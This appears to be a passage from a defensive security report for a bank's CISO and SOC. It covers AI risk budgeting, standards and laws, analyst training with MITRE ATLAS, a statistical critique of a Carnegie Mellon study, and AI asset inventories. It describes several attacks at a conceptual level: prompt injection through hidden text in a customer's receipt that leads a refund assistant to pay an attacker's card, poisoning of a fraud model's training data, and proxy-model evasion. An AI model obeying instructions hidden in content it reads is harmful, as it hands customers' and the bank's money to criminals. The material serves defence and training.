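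A benchmark compares the bank with similar organisations, which helps its CISO explain why she spends more or less than they do. Lagonsin reports that in the IANS and Artico survey, 74 per cent of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years said their company had clearly defined who owns AI governance, compared with 40 per cent of pessimists. The bank's CISO could use that to argue for naming an owner. But the survey compares how CISOs feel, so it can't show that naming an owner made any company safer.

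Benchmarking against peers can also make inaction look acceptable. Most organisations in an earlier IANS study had never tested their AI systems by attacking them. A bank that hadn't done so either would be typical, but like the others, it wouldn't know whether its controls work.

A list of possible gaps avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what other companies do. Writing for SANS, Zeltser explains how a security leader can use the AI Defense Matrix to make one. The matrix has a row for each of eight classes of AI asset and a column for each of NIST's six security functions, which makes 48 cells. The leader starts with the governance column, settles who owns what, and then checks whether the security programme has anything that belongs in each cell. For example, the cell for detecting attacks on an agent's connecting software covers tests for prompt injection and alerts on odd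 agent behaviour, and it would be empty at the bank.

The number of filled cells would be a poor score. An empty cell may be harmless if the bank doesn't have that kind of asset or if little could go wrong with it, and Zeltser says he and Yu aren't certain they grouped the eight classes correctly.

### A question from a customer or an insurer

A retailer that handles its refunds through the bank might send it a questionnaire about the assistant. Its questions could come from ETSI's standard, which requires an organisation that works with an outside provider to carry out due diligence and recommends making sure the provider follows the standard too. The bank would have to put similar questions to the company that runs its language model.

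The retailer's contract has a value and a renewal date, but an attack on the assistant has neither. An insurer has similar leverage if it can raise the premium or refuse to cover losses that an agent causes. Insurance specifically for agents still seems rare. In BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), about one in seven of the 70 respondents to a question on AI controls were using or piloting it.

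The weakness of questionnaires is that they tend to ask whether a control exists. The bank could truthfully answer that it filters the assistant's input, even though 14 test receipts got past the filter. A customer learns more by asking for the results of the bank's last test of the filter. CISOs may also have a personal motive to keep the paperwork in order, since 69 per cent of those in the Trellix survey worried about their own liability. A completed form could help to protect the CISO without making the refund system any safer.

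### A loss estimate for the assistant

Boards compare risks in money, so the CISO estimates this one in dollars. All the figures are assumptions. She assumes a 5 per cent chance each year that criminals will cause a serious loss through the assistant, at a cost of $2 million in refunds, investigation, compensation and days without the service. For $60,000 a year, the bank could pay somebody to check refunds that the assistant requests after reading an outside document, which she expects would halve that chance.

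The expected yearly loss is the chance multiplied by the cost, which is 5 per cent of $2 million, or $100,000. Halving the chance saves $50,000. On these figures, the control costs more than it saves, because its price is $60,000.

| Yearly chance of the loss | Expected yearly loss | Saved by the control | Saving minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $20,000 | $10,000 | −$50,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
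| 6% | $120,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 | +$40,000 |

The break-even chance is the cost of the control divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk the control removes. Here that is $60,000 divided by $1 million, or 6 per cent. The decision therefore depends on whether the true chance, which nobody has measured, is 5 per cent or a little more than 6.

Nobody is likely to measure a bank's yearly chance of a serious loss precisely. Estimating a rate of about 5 per cent to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 7,300 bank-years of records, such as 730 similar banks over ten years. Every bank would have to notice every attack, and the attacks would have to stay the same for the whole decade. Rougher data would still help, because a rate of 1 per cent and a rate of 10 per cent lead to opposite decisions. If 100 banks with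 good logs pooled a single year of incidents, they would expect about one serious loss at the lower rate and about ten at the higher.

A test helps with a different part of the estimate, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The CISO might have reached 5 per cent by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a capable gang tries and a 50 per cent chance that it succeeds. After 14 of 20 test receipts get through, 50 per cent looks far too low, because a gang can send thousands of receipts and learn from the failures. If success is nearly certain, the overall chance is close to 10 per cent and the control saves $40,000 more than it costs. The test can't show how likely a gang is to try, so she needs incident data for that.

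She should also ask what the control halves, since the spreadsheet might list two very different controls as "50 per cent". A filter that stops half of all malicious receipts barely reduces the chance of a serious loss, because the gang can send twice as many. A person who spots the pattern on the first day might reduce that chance a great deal.

According to *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October, such an estimate should go in the technology team's risk register, which the enterprise uses to build a profile of all its risks. The board could then see the assistant's risk alongside those of bad loans and branch robberies. The entry should give a range and identify who chose the figures, because "$100,000 a year" on its own looks like a measurement.

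### Standards and laws

A legal duty applies regardless of the estimated loss. Most of the documents people cite to CISOs impose no legal duty, though some are worded as if they did.

ETSI's standard has the most demanding wording. Under it, the bank is a system operator for the assistant, and both developer and operator for the fraud model. Operators "shall" keep an inventory of AI assets, log system and user actions, test a system before deploying it, and maintain and test an incident plan. Organisations "shall" also give staff AI security training suited to their roles. But operators only "should" analyse their logs, so a bank could meet the logging requirement without ever looking at what it had collected.

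The standard also lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they apply. So a bank that follows the standard could still turn down the $60,000 control, as long as it had analysed the threat first.

ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it, but companies had no such deadline. Estonia's catalogue lists no related directives or regulations for the national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard binds the bank if a contract, a regulator or a law requires it, or in effect if the bank tells customers that it complies.

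Much of ETSI's text comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which defines "shall" as a requirement of a voluntary code. About 80 per cent of respondents to the government's consultation endorsed the plan for a code and a global standard. The government intends to update the code to match ETSI's text.

NIST's documents mainly supply a vocabulary. Megas and colleagues describe their draft Cyber AI Profile as "a consistent and common approach for discussing" AI in security planning, and it builds on a voluntary framework. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft during 2026, but the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments" in November. NIST's control overlays adapt its existing control catalogue to AI, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from them as apply. NIST (2026)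 released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents on 9 November, intended to establish a common language.

The term for AI in these documents' titles is changing. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep their titles, so a search for either term alone will miss some.

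Voluntary guidance can become compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, points out that US government contractors must implement NIST's general control catalogue, and that NIST publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade. A CISO who adopts the AI guidance's vocabulary early may have less to rewrite if the guidance becomes compulsory.

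Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reported as in force from 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

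Article 15 probably covers neither of the bank's two systems. The Act's list includes models that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud, and a refund assistant doesn't obviously fit any of its categories. If the bank built a model to score loan applicants in the EU, Article 15 would apply to it.

| Document | Status in November 2026 | What it creates for the bank |
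| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | A vocabulary |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | In development; an outline exists for predictive AI | Optional advice on existing controls |
| NIST's catalogue of attacks on agents | Draft; comments close on 18 December 2026 | A vocabulary |
| ETSI's standard | Adopted | Requirements, but only if the bank adopts them or something else imposes them |
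| UK code | Published; update planned | Voluntary requirements |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | A duty for high-risk systems, probably neither of these two |

Neither ETSI's standard nor the UK code recommends products. If somebody tells the CISO that "the new standards require" a particular product, she can ask for the clause and the law that makes it binding.

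### Alarming numbers, and reassuring ones

Zeltser describes a day at RSAC 2026, a large security conference, where vendor after vendor told him they secured AI or used AI for security, sometimes claiming both in the same sentence. By the evening he couldn't tell which pitches matched the controls his programme needed. This is one executive's account, which he uses to introduce his own planning grid. But he has built security products himself, and a less experienced buyer is unlikely to find it easier.

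The Trellix survey shows how an alarming number can mislead. Respondents at 95 per cent of the companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. Pogorelec points out that this figure counts any link and doesn't show how many incidents were serious. Of the 600 companies, 587 reported some kind of insider incident, so the survey probably included many minor ones. On average, AI systems accounted for 28 per cent of incidents, and careless or mistaken people for 43 per cent.

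If somebody put 95 per cent into the loss estimate instead of 5, the $60,000 control would appear to save $950,000 a year. That result would be absurd despite the correct arithmetic, because the survey did not measure the chance of a $2 million loss. BCG's slides report that 89 per cent of organisations experienced "AI-enabled attacks", which could be misused in a similar way. That total appears to include staff who use unapproved AI tools or paste company data into them, neither of which requires an attacker.

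Exaggeration does harm mainly by discrediting accurate warnings. A CISO who hears that nearly every company has suffered an AI incident, but whose own team finds none, may dismiss the whole subject as marketing and become less likely to listen to the engineer with 14 successful receipts. Alarm can also lead CISOs to buy products instead of making cheap fixes that earn vendors nothing, such as the rule that limits refunds to the original card, which might take an engineer a few days.

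Reassuring numbers also need careful interpretation. Nick Kakolowski of IANS takes the low risk ratings from CISOs with mature programmes as a sign that the problem isn't unsolvable. This assumes that the programmes provide real protection, but CISOs would give the same ratings if the programmes only made them feel safe.

BCG's survey, which covered harm as well as worry, offers some evidence that AI security controls protect companies. Respondents with at least seven controls in use reported significant harm from AI-related threats less often than those with three or fewer. Companies with more controls usually also have more monitoring and should therefore notice more attacks, so the lower figure is mildly encouraging. But the comparison includes only 18 respondents with many controls and 26 with few, and one different answer among the 18 would change their percentage by more than five points.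 Respondents also judged for themselves which harm was significant, and a confident team may be less likely to apply that label.

The bank can compare its own CISO's rating with the result of the receipt test without knowing which reading is right for other companies.

### A one-page brief for the bank's CISO

The brief should ask for a decision that she can make on the day she reads it. For the assistant, it would contain the following:

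1. The request. Approve a rule in the refund software that limits each refund to the original card and the purchase price, then repeat the test within 30 days. Postpone the $60,000 control until the new result is in.
2. The evidence. On a stated date, the assistant paid out on 14 of 20 harmless test receipts. Give one example in full, name the control that people had expected to stop it, and say whether anyone noticed.
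3. The possible loss. A serious attack might cost $2 million. The $60,000 control pays if the yearly chance of such a loss is above 6 per cent. The security team's guess after the test is 10 per cent, and it is only a guess.
4. What already works. The bank's logins, network zones and patching protect the servers around the assistant, so the request doesn't pay for them again.
5. Duties. List any customer contract or insurance policy that requires AI controls, with its renewal date. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't cover the assistant, but the legal team should confirm this.
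6. What the bank doesn't know. It can't say how often criminals try this attack. It keeps no record of what the assistant reads, so its count of zero incidents is very weak evidence.
7. The owner, and what would change the advice. Name one person who is responsible for the rule and the second test. If the rule brings the possible loss below $1.2 million, the $60,000 control no longer pays even at a 10 per cent chance, and the bank should drop it.

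## What should blue teams be taught, and does the training work?

What analysts should be able to do after training is a better starting point for a syllabus than a list of attacks. Suppose the bank's CISO approves the refund rule. Before the second test, her SOC manager asks for two days to train the analysts, and she asks what they will be able to do afterwards that they can't do now.

### What an analyst has to be able to do

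An analyst needs to be able to read the log of an application built on a model. The bank doesn't yet record what its assistant reads, so the analysts would practise on a training copy that does, and that lacks the new refund rule. One refund might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 09:14:02 | Customer asks when a parcel will arrive and attaches a receipt |
| 09:14:03 | Assistant reads the receipt and the help page on refunds |
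| 09:14:05 | Assistant requests a $180 refund to the card ending 4471 |
| 09:14:06 | Refund system approves the request |

Blue teams should be taught to trace every detail of an agent's action back to the text that supplied it. An analyst trained to investigate stolen passwords checks the account and its permissions and finds both in order. She should also ask where the card number 4471 came from. The customer paid with a different card and didn't mention this one, and the number appears only in the receipt, in white text.

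She also has to tell an attack from a fault. If the assistant makes 30 wrong refunds in a morning, the cause may be criminals, a change the provider made to the model overnight, or a colleague's mistake in a help page. She can start by checking who received the money. Thirty refunds to three cards suggest theft, while duplicate refunds to 30 different customers suggest a fault. She can then replay a suspicious message in a test copy that can't pay anyone, repeating the test because a model's answers vary. If the assistant requests the refund in 13 of 20 replays with the receipt and in none of 20 without it, the receipt is almost certainly the cause, and she can check it for an instruction.

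She needs the data scientists' help with the fraud model. If losses rise just after a monthly retraining, they can score the same payments with the previous version. If the old version declines them, something went wrong in the retraining, perhaps through poisoned data. If both versions approve them, thieves may have found a gap that existed before the retraining.

Containing an AI agent is different from disabling the clerk's account, because switching off the assistant leaves more than 8,000 messages an hour unanswered. An analyst should know how to withdraw the assistant's permission to pay refunds while it continues to answer questions, stop refunds already in the queue, and save the conversation before anyone resets the system. She also needs to know whether she may take these steps outside working hours without asking for approval.

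Finally, she has to know whom to call. The product team owns the standing prompt, the data scientists own the fraud model, and the outside provider has a security contact whose number should not be stored only on one engineer's phone.

### A two-day syllabus

The bank could cover these tasks in about 11 hours:

| Session | What the analysts do | How the bank checks the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
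| The two systems (2 hours) | Follow one refund and one card payment from start to finish | Each analyst marks every point where an outsider's text or data enters |
| Reading the log (3 hours) | Read 20 logged conversations, some of which contain injected instructions | She finds the instructions and doesn't accuse the innocent customers |
| Attack or fault (3 hours) | Work through six cases, including a bad model update and a poisoned training set | She names the evidence that would change her mind |
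| Containment (2 hours) | Withdraw the refund permission in a test copy and save the records | A colleague times her |
| The ML team (1 hour) | Go through one case with the data scientists and the product team | She reaches the right person without help |

The syllabus leaves out the mathematics of altering an input to fool a model. A few specialists may want it, but an analyst can investigate a series of unusual payments without calculating gradients, and most documented attackers didn't calculate them.

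Machine-learning engineers need training too. They should learn that an attacker can often reach a model through its normal inputs, without breaking into anything, since several practitioners in the earlier interviews assumed otherwise. They should also learn to preserve evidence. A data scientist who notices strange behaviour will naturally want to retrain the model, but if he overwrites the old version and its data, nobody can find out what happened. He should save both and call the SOC. Engineers should also give the query service and the training pipeline separate accounts, because if the two share credentials, an analyst can't contain one without stopping the other.

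The last session is important even though it lasts only an hour, because each team may be relying on the other, as the banking manager whom Mink and colleagues interviewed was. The session won't fix that, but each team will at least learn what the other assumes.

### MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue in a familiar form

Analysts can learn about these attacks from ATLAS instead of research papers. It describes attacks on AI systems in the same format as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary networks, which most analysts already know. Both group behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting in or stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which was created to put attacks from the research literature into that format.

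By October 2021 the catalogue had 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE had taken from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques and 15 case studies (MITRE, 2021). The May 2026 edition has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, or about 170 including sub-techniques (MITRE, 2026). EC-Council, which sells security certificates, reports 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from a firm that trains blue teams, explains the two tactics that have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers the attacker's level of access to a model, from sending queries to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building a backdoor or a model to practice on.

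One technique under staging, Create Proxy AI Model, covers a gang training an imitation of the bank's fraud model on the bank's approvals and refusals. ATLAS has a separate technique, Evade AI Model, for when the gang uses a stolen card to make a payment that fooled the imitation. Separating these steps teaches the analyst that she can catch the gang while it collects answers or when it spends the money, but not in between. The gang trains the imitation and practices against it on its own computers, where the bank can't see.

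Case studies give trainers realistic material. Zenity Labs, a vendor's research arm, describes one it contributed to ATLAS, in which an outsider manipulates Microsoft 365 Copilot so that it gives false answers to an employee who asks for a supplier's bank details. A SOC could rehearse that case almost unchanged. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for the techniques attackers most depend on. When time is short, it makes sense to teach those techniques first.

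Trainers should not try to teach all 101 techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a marking in the catalogue for the level of evidence behind each technique. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort the techniques by level. A trainer could use it to leave out techniques that nobody has yet seen outside a laboratory, and then keep only those that apply to an assistant and a fraud model.

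Course material also dates quickly. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, so a course written that month and never revised would lack about a third of the May 2026 list. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. Some of the new material has also reached ATT&CK, whose October 2026 edition adds techniques that focus on AI or use it (MITRE's *Updates* (2026)), so analysts who follow only ATT&CK will still encounter part of the subject.

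Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by a software consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick. This is plausible and comes from practitioners, but it is one firm's testimony, so it is limited evidence that a shared catalogue makes a team better at its job. An analyst who knows the name of every technique can still miss the signs that one is being used.

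### Courses, challenges, labs and tabletop exercises

SANS, ISACA and CompTIA all sell courses or certificates in AI security. They appeal to CISOs, who can buy them this week and show the certificates to an auditor. A course is a reasonable way to learn how a language model works and what the attacks are called. The exam shows that someone can answer questions about an attack they already know is there, but it doesn't test whether they would notice one unprompted.

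In a capture-the-flag challenge, players attack a practice system until it reveals a hidden piece of text, the flag. This is a good way to learn how an attack works. Someone who has talked a chatbot into giving up a secret is unlikely to believe that an email filter would have prevented the attack. But the challenge gives players practice in attacking, and a blue team's work is mostly reading and making decisions.

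Practice labs come closer to that work. Staff use a copy of the real system and its logs while somebody attacks it. Cunningham and Dotter describe a MITRE project that has begun to make such attacks repeatable. Its first scenarios cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and users can choose which model to attack. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its free tool for imitating attackers. The bank could then run the same attack before and after its provider changes the model, without hiring a specialist each time.

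In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident, such as the assistant paying 40 refunds to one card, and say what they would do. This takes an afternoon and needs no software. It is the best of the four for finding out whether anyone knows who may switch the assistant off and how long that would take. Many respondents in ISACA's poll did not know how long it would take. But the exercise doesn't test whether people can carry out their plan, since they can say "we would withdraw the permission" without knowing which screen to open.

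| Form | What it suits | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Course with an exam | Vocabulary, and how the systems work | Whether she would notice the attack in a full queue |
| Capture-the-flag challenge | Seeing why an attack succeeds | Whether she can detect or stop one |
| Practice lab | Reading logs, replaying messages, containment | How she does when nobody has warned her |
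| Tabletop exercise | Authority and contacts | Whether anyone can carry out the steps |

A lab suits the three middle sessions of the bank's syllabus, and a tabletop exercise suits the last one. A course could replace the first session, though an outside course won't cover the bank's refund system.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both professionals' views and the effect of a hands-on challenge. They first gave a ten-minute survey to 12 people who worked in security or machine learning. They recruited participants partly through a women's cybersecurity conference in 2023 and partly through their university's alumni message board.

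Five of the 12 had encountered a security vulnerability while working on a machine-learning project. Seven kept up with threats to such systems, mostly through social media and other online sources, and nobody mentioned capture-the-flag challenges. When asked what companies should do, several suggested technical training for machine-learning engineers. One recommended "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together on an exercise.

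The study's main result is weak evidence for sending engineers on security courses. The researchers found that concern about attacks on models went with a background in security and not with one in machine learning. But they measured concern mainly by asking how relevant security is to machine learning, and 11 of the 12 participants answered "extremely" or "moderately" relevant, which leaves little variation to explain.

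The paper's main table gives six tests, one for each pairing of experience or education with security, machine learning or privacy. An appendix adds a seventh, which compares security experience with a yes-or-no answer. The researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing a relationship at least that strong when none exists, was below 0.05. With six independent tests, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 26 per cent, so a common correction divides the threshold by six, to about 0.008. The main table's two security results, 0.017 for experience and 0.035 for education, are both above that.

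There is a more basic problem with the numbers. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, but their appendix stops one step early. It works out the probability of the exact table of answers that they got. The p-value is the sum of that probability and those of all the other possible tables that are no more likely. Any single table of 12 people spread over many boxes is improbable, just as any particular hand of cards is. Finishing the sum from the counts in the appendix changes the picture:

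| Background | Figure that Kakkad and colleagues give | p-value from their counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning experience | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the six is below even the uncorrected threshold, and neither is the seventh test's figure, which goes from 0.007 in the appendix to 0.21. In both the paper's text and its main table, education was related to concern about privacy and work experience wasn't. But the 0.001 for privacy education, the only one of the six figures that would still be significant after the correction, is an arithmetic error, since the formula printed beside it gives 0.177.

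Even the direction of the differences fits the headline claim poorly. Of the seven participants with some security education, one called security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without it. Three of the four with machine-learning education said the same, compared with one of the eight without it. With so few people, this probably means nothing either way. The researchers say the sample is too small to generalise to the industry, and that many participants had studied at Carnegie Mellon.

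For the second study, the researchers built two challenges and gave them to 15 students, paying each $50 for an hour. They had advertised on posters for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and 14 of the 15 had used such challenges before. Only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from those earlier challenges, while nine had learned about attacks on websites.

The first challenge, a program called LollyAI, retrained itself on whatever sentences the player typed. The player had to feed it examples until it recognised six kinds of bakery product with at least 80 per cent confidence. Twelve of the 15 managed this within the 15 minutes. The player is training the model properly, not attacking it, but the exercise shows how a user's input becomes part of a model, which is the route that poisoning takes. The second challenge, which nobody solved, did require the player to poison a model.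 A bakery's chatbot learned from its conversations, and the player had to make it mistake one brand of cookie for something else so that customers couldn't order it.

After the challenges, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and they were more positive about using such challenges to learn about machine learning. Their opinion of challenges as a way to learn security fell slightly. These attitudes changed over one hour, among volunteers who already liked this kind of puzzle, and there was no comparison group. Kakkad and colleagues didn't test whether the students could recognise a poisoned dataset afterwards, and there is some reason to doubt that they could, since all 15 failed the only poisoning task. The results suggest that a challenge can hold people's interest, and that 15 minutes is too short for a hard one.

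### A warning from phishing training

Phishing training has been studied much more than training in machine-learning security, and the evidence is discouraging. Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month trial of this method on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of five groups. Four groups received different kinds of lesson when they clicked, while the fifth, a control group, saw only an error page.

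The trained groups' click rate on the fake emails was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31 per cent clicked on one about the vacation policy. The trained groups did about as badly as the untrained group on the vacation message.

The hospital also required a security course every year. People who had just completed it clicked as often as people who had completed it long before. The comparison wasn't randomised and can't rule out a small, lasting benefit for everyone who took the course. But it is evidence against using a recent completion date as a sign of a safer employee, as it is used in many compliance reports.

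One reason for the poor result is that few users read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24 per cent of users completed the material. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that a third closed the page immediately. People who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click a phishing link later, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who finish a lesson may already be more careful.

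*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of employees at a partner company, suggests another explanation. It found that such training works mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat, and that phishing is a problem of attention more than of knowledge.

There are two reasons to expect more from training SOC analysts. A nurse who clicks on a fake email is busy with something else, whereas an analyst is paid to be suspicious and has time to look. The analyst may also lack knowledge, because nothing in her career has taught her to ask where an assistant got a card number. However, she has a long queue too, and an attack on the assistant may not look like an alert. The trial gives no estimate of how well training would work for SOC analysts. It does show that completion rates are a poor measure, and that a plausible programme can run for years at considerable expense before anyone checks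 it against a control group.

The researchers recommended that organisations put more effort into technical measures such as two-factor login. The bank's equivalent is its rule limiting refunds to the original card, which works even if an analyst isn't paying attention. Training is meant for attacks that such rules can't prevent.

### Staging incidents before and after

The 20 receipts that persuaded the CISO tested the bank's controls. To test its training, the bank would have to stage incidents and see how its analysts handle them.

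Suppose several banks pool their analysts and divide them at random into three groups. One takes the two-day course. Another gets only an email saying that staged attacks on AI systems may appear in the coming months. The third gets nothing until the trial ends, then takes the course. The email group is included because of the phishing research, to check whether a reminder alone produces most of the course's benefit. If it does, banks could get most of that benefit for much less money. Analysts on the same shift should be in the same group, or the trained ones will teach the others.

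Each analyst faces staged incidents before and after the training. The incidents run in a copy of the systems, and the copy's alerts arrive in her normal queue. She doesn't know when they will come, but someone senior does and can stop the exercise. Some incidents should be faults, such as a bad model update, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by calling everything an attack.

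The two times that matter are detection time, from the first harmful action until the analyst declares an incident, and containment time, from that declaration until the agent can do no more damage. The banks have to decide beforehand how to count missed incidents. If they ignore them, an analyst who catches two of ten incidents in ten minutes each looks four times as fast as a colleague who catches all ten in 40 minutes each. If they count each miss as the full four hours of the exercise, the first analyst's average becomes 194 minutes, which is a fairer measure.

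The incidents will differ in difficulty, perhaps as much as the phishing emails did, so half of each group should get set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half should get them in the reverse order. The untrained group is still necessary because people improve with practice. Suppose the trained analysts' average detection time falls from 150 minutes to 70, while the untrained analysts' average falls from 145 to 100 over the same period. Of the trained analysts' 80-minute improvement, 45 minutes probably came from having seen a staged incident before, and about 35 from the course.

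One bank is too small to run this trial alone. If 40 per cent of untrained analysts and 70 per cent of trained ones would catch a given incident, a trial that scores each analyst once needs about 42 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Testing each analyst on several incidents would reduce that number somewhat. The banks should also repeat the test about six months later, because in earlier studies reviewed by Ho and colleagues, people's scores on security quizzes were back to their old level after four or five months.

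A bank that can't join such a trial can still stage two or three incidents a year and record how long its analysts take to respond. It won't know how much of any improvement came from the course, but it will learn before a real attack whether its analysts need ten minutes or three hours to stop the assistant from paying refunds.

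## How are AI systems brought into the asset inventory and the logs?

The asset inventory, the organisation's list of the systems it has to protect, should include any AI assistant that pays refunds, along with its owner and the account it uses to pay them. An analyst who can look these up can stop the assistant faster. To learn why a refund went to the wrong card, she also needs a log of what the assistant read.

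The bank can build the asset inventory and set up logging in one pass. It finds its AI systems, records what each one consists of and can reach, names an owner for each, maps the threats, and then decides what to log. Logging comes last because the threat map shows which steps of an attack the logs need to record.

### Finding the systems

The CISO knows about the assistant and the fraud model. A search will probably find more AI systems, but no single set of records shows all of them. The web proxies that Gartner's analysts recommended for this purpose show which AI services staff visit from the bank's computers. The account system lists the service accounts and keys that programs use, some of which will belong to agents. Searching the engineers' code finds programs that call a hosted model, and expense claims show subscriptions that departments bought themselves.

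The proxies don't cover an employee's own phone. None of these searches will reliably find an AI feature that a supplier switches on inside a product the bank already uses, because staff keep visiting the same address and the bill may stay the same. The bank has to ask the supplier about such features, and ask its own staff about small programs they have made by describing what they want to an AI tool. *Making Sense of Security for AI* counts these programs among the assets to protect and notes that they bypass the usual release process. Staff are more likely to disclose them if the bank promises not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

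The SOC can easily overlook its own AI tools. *The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, leaves the use of AI for security to Yu's older Cyber Defense Matrix, since most security products now contain some AI. A SOC that worked only from the newer matrix might therefore omit the model that sorts its alerts from its inventory. That omission becomes more serious once the bank logs the assistant's conversations, because text from strangers, including any hidden instructions, then enters the SIEM, where the alert-sorting model may read it.

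### What an inventory entry contains

The assistant's entry should list the exact version of the hosted model, its data sources (help pages, customers' emails and their attachments), the tools it can call, and the account it acts with, including the $200 limit. The fraud model's entry should also identify the copy of the payment records used to train the current version.

A provider may offer a general model name that always points to its newest version. If the bank's software uses that name, the version recorded in the inventory becomes wrong when the provider updates the model, and an analyst who sees 30 unusual refunds the next morning can't tell that the model changed. Zeltser and Yu recommend version pinning for hosted models, which means requesting one fixed version until the customer decides to switch.

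An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can supply part of the entry. It lists an AI system's components, such as models, datasets and software packages, usually with their versions and origins. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, which does the same for ordinary programs. If someone reports a flaw in a package that loads model files, the bank can search its AIBOMs for that package instead of calling every team.

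An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) describes what went into a system before anyone used it. It doesn't cover data that arrives during use, such as a receipt that a customer forwards, and it may not show that the assistant can pay refunds or who can revoke that permission. In Zeltser and Yu's grid, the AIBOM belongs with models and the software that connects them, while customers' messages and agents' credentials have separate rows. For a hosted model, the AIBOM may give only the provider's name and a version number, because the provider needn't disclose its training data. Even an accurate AIBOM can't show whether a component is safe, because a dataset's name and version are the same whether or not it contains 250 poisoned documents.

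### Naming an owner

Each AI system needs one named person who is responsible for it, so that no team can assume another is handling it. Other teams can still do some of the work. If the product manager for customer service owns the assistant, the accounts team still changes its permissions, but she approves any new tool, keeps the inventory entry current, and takes calls from the SOC about it.

Names in a spreadsheet go out of date when people change jobs. The bank could, for example, have the assistant's credentials expire every 90 days unless the owner confirms that the entry is correct. If she has left, the credentials expire and somebody has to find a new owner. The fraud model needs repeated warnings to the owner's manager instead of an expiry date, because card payments would go unchecked if it stopped working.

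The case for naming owners rests mostly on common sense, since the surveys on accountability show only a correlation.

### Mapping the threats

A threat map follows an attack from an outsider's first move to the harm. Dehghantanha draws it as a graph and labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and the condition it needs. For the fraudulent receipt, the path would be:

1. A shop hides an instruction in a receipt. This needs a customer who forwards it.
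2. The assistant reads the receipt. This needs software that passes the hidden text to the model.
3. The model requests a refund to the shop's card. This needs a model that follows the instruction and has access to the refund tool.
4. The refund system pays. This needs the absence of a rule about which card may receive the money.

The bank can record each step and try to remove each condition. The new refund rule removes the fourth condition, but the first three steps can still happen, and the bank would want to know if they did.

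Dehghantanha's list of attackers helps the team consider threats other than the receipt. It includes outsiders with no special access, people who control content that an agent reads, component suppliers, insiders, and compromised outside services. The last is easy to forget. If the assistant looks up parcels through a delivery company, a criminal who controls that company's system can put instructions in the tracking results. According to the survey, an injected prompt typically lasts for a session, whereas a poisoned document stays in the search index and can affect other users weeks later. The bank should therefore log changes to the index as well as conversations.

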